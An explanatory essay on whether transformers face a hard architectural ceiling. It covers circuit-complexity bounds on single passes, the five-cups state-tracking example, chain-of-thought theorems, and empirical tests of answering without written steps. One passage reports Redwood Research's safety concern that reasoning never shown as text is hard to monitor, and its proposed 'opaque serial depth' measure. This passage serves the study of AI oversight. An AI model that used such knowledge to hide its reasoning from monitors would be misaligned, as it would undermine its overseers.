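# Do language models face a hard architectural ceiling? Transformer limits and step-by-step reasoning

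## What does a transformer compute, and what would a hard ceiling be?

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every piece of text that could come next. Nearly all of today's large language models, including GPT, Claude and Gemini, are transformers, a type of neural network that Ashish Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017. Theorists have since studied which problems a transformer can solve, however well it is trained. Some of their theorems show limits on the computation a transformer can do each time it produces a piece of text. Others show that a transformer that writes out intermediate steps and reads them back can in principle compute anything a computer can. Whether language models face a hard ceiling depends on how these results fit together, and on how far the second kind applies in practice, where memory is finite, training is imperfect,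 steps go wrong and computation costs money.

### How a transformer produces text

A transformer receives text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026), a survey of the theory, describes the computation that follows as a chain of functions on vectors, which are lists of numbers. An input layer turns each token into a vector by adding one vector for the token itself to another for its position in the text. Each later layer takes the whole sequence of vectors and returns a new sequence with the same number of vectors.

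Inside a layer, attention comes first. It moves information between positions. From the vector at position $i$ the layer computes a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, using matrices of weights that training has set. It compares the query at $i$ with the keys at other positions, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and gives position $i$ the weighted average of the values:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad y_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

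Here $d$ is the dimension of the key vectors. The sums stop at $i$ because, in a transformer that generates text, each position attends only to itself and earlier positions. After attention, a small feed-forward network transforms the vector at each position separately.

Within a layer, no position depends on another position's output, so the hardware can process them all at once. This is a large part of why transformers train so efficiently. The number of layers is a design choice that stays the same for every input; modern models have "scores" of them, according to Quanta Magazine's *Chatbot Software Begins to Face Fundamental Limitations*. A longer input therefore adds work within each layer but doesn't add layers. For example, a network with 80 layers runs 80 consecutive layers of computation whether it is processing a ten-word question or a novel.

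After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into a probability for each possible next token, and the surrounding software picks one. A single pass is one run of the input through all the layers, and it produces one token. The software then appends that token to the input and runs the network again, repeating this until the model produces a token that marks the end. Within a pass, results move only from lower layers to higher ones. A lower layer can use a higher layer's result only in a later pass, through a token added to the input.

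That loop lets a model use a chain of thought, which is intermediate text that it writes and then reads back before giving its answer. Early versions came from users putting worked solutions in the prompt. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write long chains of thought, usually by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour led to correct or well-scored answers. Many systems also have tool use. The model writes a command, ordinary software carries it out (by running a program or searching a database, for example), and the output is added to the text that the model reads next.

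All of this text has to fit into the context window, the fixed maximum number of tokens a model can read at once. Kolaitis and Sengupta give 256,000 tokens as a typical large value. The question and the chain of thought share this window.

### Five cups

The running example is a puzzle in which five cups stand in a row, in the order A B C D E, and someone reads out a list of swaps. The task is to give the final order of the cups for a list of any length. For example, suppose the list swaps the cups in positions 1 and 3, then those in positions 3 and 5, then those in positions 2 and 4. The row changes to C B A D E, then to C B E D A, then to C D E B A.

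*The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) presents the same puzzle with balls, and again as a story in which five people trade coins. The paper calls this type of problem state tracking. A text describes a sequence of updates to a situation, and the task is to give the situation after the last update. Examples include following the pieces through a chess game and following the variables in a program as it runs.

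Some state tracking is easy to shortcut. If the updates are flips of a single light switch, we don't need to follow them in order, because the result depends only on whether the number of flips is odd or even. With cups the order matters. Doing the first two swaps above in reverse order gives E D A B C, so counting how often each swap occurred is not enough. The order also matters with three or four cups, but their possible rearrangements form what mathematicians call a solvable group, which lets us break the puzzle into simpler counting problems. Five is the smallest number of cups for which the group is not solvable, which is why theoretical papers often use five.

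A person would write down the row after every swap and look only at the latest row. A chain of thought can do the same. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) uses random swaps of five objects as one of its training tasks, and in its simplest format the model writes out all five places after each swap. Without written steps, the model has to process the whole list of swaps and produce the answer in a single pass through its layers.

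### Circuits, and how deep they need to be

Theorists compare transformers with circuits to determine precisely what one pass through the layers can compute. A circuit consists of gates, each of which takes some bits (zeros and ones) and outputs one bit. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate if at least one is, and a majority gate if more than half are. A NOT gate reverses its single input. The size of a circuit is the number of its gates. Its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output, which is how many stages must run one after another even with unlimited parallel hardware.

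Each circuit accepts inputs of only one length, so solving a problem takes a family of circuits, one for each input length $n$. A simple procedure must be able to generate the whole family, because otherwise the answers could be built into the wiring. Complexity theorists study how the circuits' size and depth grow with $n$. In the circuit classes below, size grows at most polynomially, meaning no faster than some fixed power of $n$.

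The cup example shows the role of depth. To track 1,024 swaps, a circuit can first group neighbouring swaps into 512 pairs. Each pair amounts to one rearrangement of the row. Five cups have only 120 possible rearrangements, so a small fixed circuit can combine any pair, and all 512 of these circuits can work at the same time. Pairing the results again leaves 256 rearrangements, then 128, and after ten rounds only one, which gives the final order. Doubling the list adds one round, so about a million swaps take twenty. Depth therefore grows with the logarithm of the list's length, which is very slow but has no limit. Could a cleverer circuit use a fixed number of rounds for a list of any length?

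The classes that the rest of the argument needs differ mainly on this point.

| Class | What its circuits may use | A problem in the class | Strictly smaller than the next class? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC0 | Fixed depth; AND, OR and NOT gates, with any number of inputs per gate | Adding two numbers | Yes, proved |
| TC0 | The same, plus majority gates | Multiplying two numbers; sorting a list of numbers | Widely believed, not proved |
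| NC1 | Depth that grows with the logarithm of the input length; gates with at most two inputs | Final order of five cups | Widely believed, not proved |
| P | No restriction on depth: everything an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time | Working out the output of any given circuit | (last class considered here) |

Each class contains the one before it. AC0 is strictly smaller than TC0, because no AC0 circuits can compute majority, while TC0 circuits have it as a gate. None of the higher classes has been proved strictly larger than TC0. In August 2026, Kolaitis and Sengupta listed whether TC0 equals P as an open question. NC1 lies between the two, so a proof that TC0 is smaller than NC1 would have settled that question too. Merrill and colleagues say that no problem in P is known to lie outside TC0 without an extra assumption.

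The extra assumption is almost always that TC0 and NC1 differ. Tracking rearrangements of five or more objects, such as the cups, is NC1-complete, as *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) explains. This means that every other problem in NC1 can be translated into it. If TC0 circuits could solve the cups problem for lists of every length, they could solve everything in NC1, and the two classes would be the same. So the cups problem lies outside TC0 if and only if the two classes differ.

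Most specialists would be astonished if TC0 equalled NC1, but nobody has proved that the two differ. In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of its models had disproved another conjecture, the exponential time hypothesis, which holds that for some problems no method does much better than trying nearly every possible answer. Hundreds of studies rely on it. In an interview in The Standard, *Shock, vindication, regret*, the two computer scientists who proposed the hypothesis and a prominent doubter said they were helping to organise an independent review. In November the same two companies published proofs of another old conjecture, about the limits of arithmetic formulas, as reported in Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026). Neither claim settles whether TC0 equals NC1, but both are reasons to give a date when calling the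 question open.

A transformer's layers correspond to the stages of a circuit, so a fixed number of layers corresponds to a fixed circuit depth. Attention averages over many positions, which is the sort of operation majority gates are useful for. Under standard assumptions, a single pass through a transformer can be proved to lie inside TC0.

### What "cannot solve" means when every input is finite

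One objection is that every real model has a limited context window, so it can only process lists of swaps up to some maximum length. A large enough fixed circuit can handle every list up to that length, for example by storing all the answers.

Strobl, Merrill and colleagues (2023) reply in *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* that with a cap on length, every problem becomes a finite table and many of the classes one wants to distinguish collapse into one. They add that the practical maximum keeps rising, and that some of the theory's predictions already show up at modest lengths. The reply seems right to me as a defence of the method, but it means that the results should be read as claims about all lengths. Saying that single passes cannot solve the cups means that no one network gives the right order for lists of every length. A particular network might still handle every list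 of up to fifty swaps, and a bigger one might handle five hundred.

### Four claims that share a name

People use "ceiling", "limit" and "fundamental limitation" for at least four different claims about language models, and the cups can illustrate each.

1. A single pass cannot solve the problem. Given a long enough list of swaps and no room to write, the network gets the final order wrong, whatever its weights. This claim concerns the work behind one token, and it leaves open what happens when the model writes down the row after each swap.

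2. No amount of written steps can solve the problem. This is the hard ceiling proper: a class of problems that no system of the given architecture can solve, whatever its training, its written steps or its budget. Every computer has a ceiling of this type, since no program can decide for all programs whether they will eventually stop. The claim is interesting only if the ceiling for transformers is lower than the one for ordinary computers.

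3. A solution exists, but training does not find it. Some setting of the weights would make the model update the row correctly for ever, and yet the model that comes out of training has picked up a habit that works for lists of twenty swaps and breaks at forty. In the usual terms, the solution is expressible but not learnable.

4. The model has learned a solution, but it is too unreliable or too costly. It updates the row correctly almost every time, and somewhere in a list of ten thousand swaps it misplaces a cup. Or it makes no mistakes, and the bill for writing out ten thousand rows exceeds what the answer is worth.

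Each claim implies a different remedy. If the model falls short only in a single pass, letting it write out intermediate steps is enough. A failure of training requires different data or another training method, and unreliability requires checking, smaller steps or more money. Only a hard ceiling would require a change of architecture.

They also call for different evidence. A theorem about what any setting of the weights can compute does not show which setting training will reach, so Strobl and colleagues separate the study of expressivity from that of trainability. If no setting solves a task, training cannot find one, but training can easily miss a solution even when it exists. A trained model that fails at the cups may have hit any of the four. Popular accounts tend to conflate them. Quanta Magazine covers both proofs about the architecture and tests of particular trained models under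 one headline. It also quotes Haotian Ye, who helped prove one of the theorems on written steps, warning that his result concerns what a model could do in theory and that training determines how much of it a real model achieves.

### The two views

The view that transformers are fundamentally bounded holds that a network with a fixed number of layers can perform only a limited number of sequential steps. Writing out intermediate steps raises that limit but does not change the kind of system it is. On this view, there is always a larger problem of the same type that a given model cannot solve.

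One view is that written steps remove the bound, because the number of layers limits only the computation for each token, and a model can write as many tokens as the problem requires. On this view, any remaining limits on a real model come from memory, training, errors or money, and all of these limits can be eased without changing the architecture.

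## What can a transformer not do in a single pass?

Although the two views disagree about written steps, they agree about the limit on a single pass because it is a theorem. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved it in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* by showing how to convert any transformer into a circuit that carries out the same computation.

### From layers to circuits

The proof depends on one assumption about precision, the number of bits the network uses for each value it computes. Merrill and Sabharwal assume that precision grows with the logarithm of the input length $n$, so each value has at most $c \log_2 n$ bits for some constant $c$. Such a value can take at most $2^{c \log_2 n} = n^c$ different forms. Any function of it therefore fits in a lookup table with $n^c$ rows, which a circuit can implement in three levels. NOT gates invert input bits where needed, one AND gate per row recognises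 that row's input, and one OR gate per output bit combines the rows in which that bit is 1. The table may be huge, but its size is polynomial in $n$, and the circuit's depth is three for every input length.

Imitating one layer takes three of these tables in succession. The first compares two positions and gives their attention score, with copies handling all pairs at once. The second multiplies each value by its share of the attention. The third combines the output of the attention heads (parallel copies of the attention step, each with its own weights) with the position's previous vector.

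The layer also has to add up numbers from all $n$ positions, once to find the total of the scores and once to form the weighted average. A lookup table can't do this, because $n$ values together have far too many bits. Threshold gates can. These count how many of their inputs are 1, as majority gates do, and they add $n$ short numbers in some fixed depth $d_\oplus$. A layer thus costs $9 + 2d_\oplus$ levels and the input layer costs three, so a transformer with $L$ layers becomes a circuit of depth

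$$3 + (9 + 2d_\oplus)\,L$$

The formula does not depend on the input length $n$, so an 80-layer network always becomes a circuit of depth $723 + 160\,d_\oplus$. As $n$ grows, only the circuit's width increases, and it does so polynomially, which puts a single pass inside TC0.

Merrill and Sabharwal suspect that this limit comes from the parallelism that makes transformers fast to train, and they speculate that any equally parallel architecture will have a similar limit. They add that the limit could help if it narrows what a network can represent in a way that makes learning easier, but they offer no evidence for this. The theorem covers only a single pass, so it doesn't apply to a model that reads its own earlier output.

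### Precision and types of attention

Real networks use a fixed number of bits, typically 16 or 32, however long the input is. Taken literally, this limit makes them weaker than the theorem allows. To average over $n$ positions, a network must give each a weight of $1/n$, which rounds to zero when $n$ is large enough. The network then can't count across a long text, and the bound drops from TC0 to AC0. Kolaitis and Sengupta find constant precision less informative for comparing types of transformer, and most theorists work with logarithmic precision. Logarithmic precision is also a fair description of practice, since numbering the positions in a window of 256,000 tokens takes 18 bits, about what the hardware provides.

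Theorists also simplify attention. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) expresses the usual variants in one formula, which divides the attention scores by a temperature before turning them into weights. Ordinary softmax attention has a positive temperature. Average-hard attention is the limit as the temperature falls to zero, where all the weight goes to the highest-scoring position, or is split equally if several tie. Unique-hard attention picks a single position even when there is a tie.

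| Attention | Precision | A single pass stays inside |
|---|---|---|
| Unique-hard | Any | AC0 |
| Average-hard or softmax | Constant | AC0 |
| Average-hard or softmax | Logarithmic in the input length | TC0 |
| Softmax | Polynomial in the input length | TC0 |
| Average-hard | Exact fractions, no rounding | TC0 |

Kolaitis and Sengupta collect the results in the upper three rows. The lower two come from Chiang (2024), in *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0*, and they close an escape route. Until then, a transformer with much finer arithmetic might have been able to leave TC0. The lookup-table proof fails for such a network, since a table for values with $n$ bits would need $2^n$ rows. Chiang instead used known circuits for arithmetic: TC0 circuits can add or multiply $n$ long numbers, and they can approximate the exponentials in softmax with the opening terms of a power series. (The result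 for exact fractions leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step that real models use.)

The bounds are also close to tight. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, transformers with logarithmic precision can solve everything in TC0 if their vectors may grow polynomially with the input. A single pass is therefore weak only by the standards of complexity theory. Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2026) write in *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* that constant-depth transformers cannot compute multi-digit addition. The TC0 bound does not support that claim, because addition is in AC0, a smaller class within TC0. When a trained model gets a long sum wrong, the cause must be something else, such as its width or its training. Parity, the light-switch puzzle, is a well-known example of a problem that a single pass can solve but that models have trouble learning.

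### Why five cups can stand for all of NC1

The five cups are different because, as David Barrington proved in the 1980s, shuffles of five objects can carry out every computation in NC1. A small example shows most of the idea.

Suppose we want to compute "x AND y" for two bits, using only a row of cups. Take two shuffles. Shuffle S sends the cup in position 1 to position 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 4, 4 to 5, and 5 back to 1. Shuffle T sends 1 to 3, 3 to 5, 5 to 4, 4 to 2, and 2 to 1. Now write down four instructions:

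1. Do S if x is 1.
2. Do T if y is 1.
3. Undo S if x is 1.
4. Undo T if y is 1.

If x is 0, only T and its reversal remain, and they cancel. If y is 0, S and its reversal cancel. If both bits are 1, the shuffles don't cancel, because their order matters, and the row A B C D E becomes D C A E B. So the row changes exactly when "x AND y" is true. A NOT needs only one more fixed shuffle at the end, which restores the row if it had changed and changes it if it hadn't.

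Together, the four instructions move all five cups around a single loop, just as S and T do. The whole list can therefore replace S or T in a larger list, once the positions are renumbered. Repeating this substitution for each level of the circuit produces a list that simulates the entire circuit. Each level makes the list at most four times as long. An NC1 circuit has depth $k \log_2 n$ for some constant $k$, so the list has at most $4^{k \log_2 n} = n^{2k}$ instructions, which is polynomial in $n$. Each shuffle takes at most four swaps. The construction fails with four cups or fewer, because after three levels of nesting the row always returns to its starting order.

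This is why the cups are NC1-complete, and why they are beyond a single pass only if TC0 and NC1 differ.

Chiang gives an example closer to ordinary programming, a logical formula made of zeros and ones such as "(0 AND NOT 1) OR (NOT 0 AND 1)". A single pass can check that the brackets match. Working out whether the formula is true is NC1-complete, like the cups problem, so a single pass can solve either both problems or neither. Chiang also gives a nearly complete account of which regular languages a single pass can handle. These are the problems that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can solve by reading the input once. (The cups problem is one of these, with 120 states.) Earlier work by Barrington and others showed that each regular language is either NC1-complete or solvable by fixed-depth circuits with gates that count in cycles, such as odd and even. Transformers with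 average-hard attention and suitable position vectors can handle every regular language that those circuits can solve, but none of the NC1-complete ones unless TC0 equals NC1.

Under the weaker assumption that TC0 is smaller than P, a single pass also cannot solve some harder problems. According to Merrill and Sabharwal, these include solving systems of linear equations exactly and deciding, for any given grammar and sentence, whether the grammar allows the sentence.

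### The argument from communication

Another kind of proof counts the bits that attention can carry from one part of the text to another, so it needs no unproved assumption. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) applies this method to questions that combine two facts. A prompt lists $n$ facts of the form "the mother of John is Helen" and $n$ of the form "Helen is a doctor", then asks for the profession of John's mother. The network has a single layer and must produce the answer at the position of the word "John".

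In the proof, Xavier has the question, Grace has the list of mothers, and Faye has the list of professions. Grace and Faye can send messages to Xavier but not to each other. Suppose Grace tells Xavier that John's mother is Helen, and the bits in her message aren't counted. Faye still doesn't know whose profession Xavier will need, so her message has to cover everyone. There are $n^n$ possible lists of professions, and it takes $n \log_2 n$ bits to identify one. If Faye sends fewer, at least two different lists produce the same message, and Xavier will be wrong about someone whose profession differs between them.

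A single attention layer gives Faye a way to do it. The output of an attention head is a fraction, with a weighted sum of vectors on top and the total of the weights below, and each person's part of the prompt contributes separately to both. Faye can work out her share and send it to Xavier. For each head this takes $d$ numbers for the top and one for the bottom, at $p$ bits each. With $H$ heads that makes $H(d+1)p$ bits, so the layer must make mistakes whenever

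$$H(d+1)\,p < n \log_2 n$$

If the left side falls short of the right by $R$, the layer gives a wrong answer on random lists with probability at least $R / (3 n \log_2 n)$.

The theorem's statement calls $d$ the embedding dimension, which normally means the length of the full vector at each position. But the paper's definitions use $D$ for that length and $d$ for the length of a single head's output, which is what the proof counts. The difference is large in practice. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) lists 32 heads, a head dimension of 128 and 16 bits of precision for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta. These figures give $32 \times 129 \times 16 = 66{,}048$ bits, which $n \log_2 n$ passes when $n$ is about 5,300. If $d$ were the full vector length of 4,096, the threshold would be about 124,000.

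So one layer of this model must sometimes fail once each list has more than about 5,300 entries. With 10,000 entries it must get at least 17 per cent of random questions wrong. But the model has 32 layers, and two are enough to avoid the problem, because one can fetch "Helen" to John's position and the next can fetch Helen's profession. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their result does not hold for several layers. The theorem has more to do with how little one layer can do than with combining facts, since the same argument, as they remark, also rules out plain lookup when the prompt ends with "where was Einstein born?" and the answer has to appear at the last position. In a single layer, what that position searches for is set before it has received any information about whom the question concerns.

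Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, extended the method to any fixed number of layers. Their task is a chain of $L$ lookups, each of which needs the result of the one before. The prompt gives the lookup tables in reverse order, with the one needed last at the beginning. Because positions attend only backwards, the ones holding that table can do nothing to prepare the answer. The proof goes through the network layer by layer and keeps track of a large set of inputs that the later positions can't yet tell apart. After $L$ layers the set still contains inputs with different answers, provided that

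$$H d p \le n^{2^{-4L}}$$

where $n$ is now the length of the prompt. This was the first bound for networks of several layers that did not rely on a conjecture such as TC0 being smaller than NC1. It depends on the one-way flow of attention. If every position could attend to the whole text, about $\log L$ layers would do, and proving a comparable bound for networks of that kind would settle old questions about circuits.

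The inequality has very little bearing on networks that anyone has built. Kurtulush solved it for the 28-layer Qwen-2.5-7B and found that the prompt would have to be about $10^{10^{34}}$ tokens long for the bound to take effect. The bound is loose even for a network with a single layer of Llama's width, where it takes effect at about $10^{77}$ tokens.

For every number of layers, there is a chain of lookups that small networks of that depth cannot solve in one pass, but Chen and colleagues also show that a network with just one more layer can solve it. A single-layer network can solve it too if it writes down each result. Quanta Magazine's conclusion from this proof, that some compositional problems will always be beyond transformer-based language models, is therefore too broad.

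### What the theorems imply for a finite model

The circuit bound is a claim about all input lengths, so it does not specify a length at which a particular network must fail. Merrill and Sabharwal say that practical transformers may solve such problems when $n$ is small.

For the five cups, the circuit described earlier combines neighbouring swaps in pairs over and over, which takes 18 rounds for a list of 256,000 swaps. A model with 80 layers has more than four layers for each round. In each round, attention would have to fetch one rearrangement from an earlier position, and the feed-forward network would have to look up its combination with another in a table of $120 \times 120 = 14{,}400$ entries. Both steps seem feasible for a large model, so some setting of the weights could probably track five cups in one pass through any list that fits in the context window. If a large model loses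 track after thirty swaps without writing anything down, the likely reason is that training never found such a setting, and the difference between TC0 and NC1 does not explain the failure.

### How well models answer without written steps

How much a real model can do in a single pass is therefore an empirical question. Kurtulush ran three open models with between 7 and 32 billion weights on standard tests, once with a limit of 32 or 64 tokens for most answers and once with room for 2,048 tokens of reasoning. The short limit lowered the models' scores by 54 to 68 percentage points on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and by less than five points on two multiple-choice tests of knowledge.

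The more interesting result concerns how many steps a problem needs. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for Qwen-2.5-32B, the largest of the three models. MATH is a set of competition problems.

| Test and condition | 1 step | 2–3 steps | 4–6 steps | 7 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, immediate answer | 54.2 | 53.8 | 18.0 | 7.1 |
| GSM8K, written steps | 97.9 | 94.8 | 91.5 | 92.9 |
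| MATH, immediate answer | 45.5 | 31.0 | 21.7 | 15.4 |
| MATH, written steps | 88.3 | 88.4 | 85.1 | 82.7 |

Accuracy falls sharply as problems get longer when models answer immediately, but hardly changes when they write out steps. The gap remained when Kurtulush replaced the names and numbers in the word problems, so the models weren't just remembering answers from their training data. Kurtulush attributes the pattern to the architecture, but the data don't establish this, because a network that had learned to do only two or three steps per pass would produce the same figures even if its layers had room for ten. Smaller problems are that the step counts for MATH are a rough proxy based on the number of equations, the last GSM8K column contains only 14 problems, and an answer of up to 32 tokens is not strictly a single pass. Kurtulush also notes that written steps give a model both more computation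 and a place to keep results, and that the experiment can't separate the two effects.

Other researchers have tested recall with questions that combine two facts a model already knows. The facts are in the weights instead of the prompt, so the bound from Peng and colleagues doesn't apply directly. These tests are hard to design well because a model can answer correctly without combining the facts. Yang, Kassner and colleagues point out in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* that a model asked which country hosted the Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born may have seen her name and "United States" together in training, or may guess a common answer. They left out questions where the name and the answer could have appeared together.

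*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) avoided the problem by teaching models invented facts. After this training, Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o could not combine two invented facts without writing out the step between them. They sometimes could when one fact was invented and the other was real. The same network can therefore do two lookups in one pass, so a lack of layers can't be the whole explanation for the failures.

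Newer models do better. Around the end of 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested models on questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. (He died at 86, so the answer is radon.) Gemini 3 Pro, answering immediately, correctly answered 60 per cent of the questions that needed two facts and 34 per cent of those that needed three. Claude Opus 4 got 31 and 7 per cent, and did better than its successor, Opus 4.5. The limit on 2024 models at this task was therefore not a fixed property of transformers.

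Greenblatt is concerned with safety because reasoning that never appears as text is hard to monitor. In a related proposal, Redwood Research suggests that companies report a measure of their models' opaque serial depth, the longest chain of computation that does not pass through readable text. In an ordinary transformer, the depth of a single pass limits the length of that chain.

Greenblatt measured models' ability in mathematics by their time horizon, which is how long a person would need to solve the problems that a model gets right half the time. Claude Opus 4.5 estimated the human times for his test on easy competition-style problems, a weakness that Redwood Research flags prominently. Redwood Research's broader follow-up from June 2026, *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, covered 43 benchmarks and included a check that used only measured human times.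 It found that the horizon for immediate answers has been doubling about once a year, or every 246 to 387 days depending on the subject. An earlier study of software tasks, in which models could write out their reasoning, found a doubling time of 182 days. The ratio between the two figures is only approximate because the tasks differ and some of the newer benchmarks test recall as well as reasoning. Redwood Research dates the split between the two trends to the period after GPT-4 and attributes most of the progress since then to reasoning that models write out.

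## How does writing out steps lift that limit?

When a model writes a token, that token goes back in as input, so a result from the top layer re-enters at the bottom, where all the layers can work on it. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes this as resetting the depth of the result to zero. The number of stages that can run one after another therefore grows with the length of the text. An 80-layer network that writes 1,000 tokens before its answer can run about 80,000 layers in sequence to reach it.

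With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each pass can hand on at most 17 bits through the token it writes, so it matters what the model writes. In an earlier experiment, Jason Wei and colleagues prompted a model to write a row of dots before answering, with as many dots as a worked solution would have had tokens. The model did no better than when it answered directly. In Li and colleagues' theory, this is because the dots add extra passes but carry no result from one pass to the next.

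### The cups, one line at a time

A model can solve the cups puzzle by writing out the row after each swap. In the first section's example, it writes C B A D E, then C B E D A, then C D E B A. To write each row, the network needs only the row above it and the current swap. There are 120 possible rows and 10 possible swaps, so a lookup table with 1,200 entries covers every case. The ten-thousandth row uses the same table and takes as much work as the first. In a single pass, by contrast, combining neighbouring swaps in pairs takes more rounds as the list grows.

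Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) turned this idea into a proof in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*. Their network writes each row as a single token, so the previous row is the latest token. Finding the right swap in the list is harder. After writing $k$ rows, the network has to fetch swap $k + 1$, so it must count its rows and match the count against positions in the input.

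Attention makes this awkward in two ways. It computes averages, so it produces fractions such as $1/k$ instead of the count $k$. It also picks out positions by the size of a product, and the largest product need not belong to the matching number. (The number 3 multiplied by each of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 is largest at 5.) Merrill and Sabharwal solve both problems by turning each number $x$ into a direction, which layer normalisation, the rescaling step in real models, can do:

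$$\phi_x = \frac{(x,\ 1,\ -x,\ -1)}{\sqrt{2(x^2+1)}}, \qquad \phi_q \cdot \phi_k = \frac{qk+1}{\sqrt{(q^2+1)(k^2+1)}}$$

The product on the right equals 1 when $q = k$ and is smaller otherwise. For 3 and 4, for example, it is about 0.997. Dividing both $x$ and 1 by the same number leaves the direction unchanged, so the fractions don't affect the product. An attention head that puts all its weight on the highest score therefore retrieves the right swap.

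The same proof works for any process with a finite number of states, and so for every regular language. The transformer writes one token per update and one more for the answer. Tracking the cups is NC1-complete, so if TC0 and NC1 differ, a transformer that writes out a linear number of steps can solve problems that it can't solve in a single pass.

### What a given number of steps buys

Very short chains add almost nothing. Suppose a model reads 1,024 tokens and may write only $\log_2 1024 = 10$ more, each a 0 or a 1. There are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible chains. A circuit can try them all at once, keep the one that matches what the model would have written at every step, and read off the answer. When the number of steps is logarithmic in the input length, the number of possible chains is polynomial, so the circuit gets wider without getting deeper. Li and colleagues conclude that such a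 transformer stays inside TC0, or inside AC0 if its precision is constant. Merrill and Sabharwal, who had proved a looser bound, found no concrete problem on which so few steps would help.

For longer chains, let $\mathrm{CoT}(t(n))$ stand for the problems that some transformer can solve by writing $t(n)$ tokens on inputs of length $n$, and $\mathrm{TIME}(t(n))$ for those that a simple model of a computer, the Turing machine, can solve in about $t(n)$ steps. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that

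$$\mathrm{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathrm{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \widetilde{\mathrm{TIME}}(t(n)^2 + n^2)$$

where the tilde means that the bound ignores logarithmic factors. The second inclusion is the easier one. An ordinary computer can run the transformer itself, which takes $n + t(n)$ passes, and in each pass it compares one position with at most $n + t(n)$ others. The first inclusion says that a transformer can keep pace with the machine at one token per step.

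| Tokens written, for input length $n$ | Problems certainly within reach | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| About $\log n$ | No known gain over a single pass | TC0 |
| About $n$ | Every finite-state process, including the cups; everything a Turing machine does in linear time | About $n^2$ time |
| About $n^2$ | Whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way streets | About $n^4$ time |
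| Any polynomial in $n$ | Everything in P | P |

In the last row the two bounds coincide, because the square of a polynomial is still a polynomial. Transformers that write polynomially many tokens can therefore solve all the problems in P and no others. To Merrill and Sabharwal's knowledge, this is the first exact match between a type of transformer and a standard complexity class. These problems include solving systems of linear equations exactly, which a transformer cannot do in a single pass unless TC0 equals P.

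Zhou and Lu (2026), in *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers*, point out that a model whose whole written history is polynomial in length can decide only problems in P, which they call a provable ceiling. An ordinary computer that runs for polynomial time has the same ceiling. Within polynomial time, Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem rules out a lower hard ceiling for the idealised transformers it covers. However, Merrill and Sabharwal remark that running a large transformer for polynomially many passes is probably intractable in practice.

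### One logic gate per token

Li and colleagues proved a similar result for circuits, showing that a transformer can imitate any circuit of $T$ gates by writing about $T$ tokens, each the output of one gate.

To evaluate a circuit that computes "(NOT x) AND y" when x is 0 and y is 1, the model first writes 1, the output of the NOT gate, and then another 1, the output of the AND gate. The vector at each position holds the type of the next gate and the positions of its inputs. Attention fetches the input values, which are either in the question or among the tokens the model has already written, and the feed-forward network computes the gate's output. A circuit of 1,000 gates takes about 1,000 tokens whether its gates are arranged in three levels or in a single chain, so the depth that limits a single pass doesn't matter here.

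This construction needs only constant precision, and at that precision the benefit of writing out steps doesn't depend on any conjecture. Without written steps, a constant-precision transformer can compute only functions in AC0, which doesn't include majority. A polynomial-size circuit of ordinary gates can compute majority, so a transformer that writes enough steps can too. For transformers with logarithmic precision, the corresponding claim still depends on the unproved assumption that polynomial-size circuits can compute some functions that TC0 circuits can't.

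The drawback is that the position vectors encode the circuit's wiring. Each input length has its own circuit and so needs its own network, with vectors whose size grows with the logarithm of the length. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction uses one set of weights for all input lengths, although its precision has to grow with the length.

### Simulating a Turing machine

The first inclusion above, from Turing machines to transformers, takes more work to prove. A Turing machine has a tape divided into cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a finite number of internal states. A fixed table of rules gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state for each combination of current state and symbol under the head. Some Turing machine can carry out any computation that a computer can, given enough time and tape.

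The transformer never copies out the tape. Each token it writes records one step of the machine: the new state, the symbol written and the move. To produce the next token, the network has to find out which symbol is now under the head, and Kolaitis and Sengupta break this down into three operations:

1. Add up all the past moves, which gives the current position of the head.
2. Find the most recent earlier step at which the head was on the same cell.
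3. Read what the machine wrote there at that step.

If the head has never visited the cell, the cell still holds its original input symbol, or a blank if it lies past the end of the input. The feed-forward network then looks up the rule, and the model writes the next token.

Here is a machine that adds one to a binary number, simplified to a single tape. It moves right to the end of the number, then moves back left, changing each 1 to 0 until it reaches a 0, which it changes to 1. The input is 01, the number one.

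| Token | Moves so far | Head on cell | Symbol there, and its source | Symbol written, then move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 1 | 0, from the input | 0, right |
| 2 | Right | 2 | 1, from the input | 1, right |
| 3 | Right, right | 3 | Blank, past the end of the input | Blank, left |
| 4 | Right, right, left | 2 | 1, from token 2 | 0, left |
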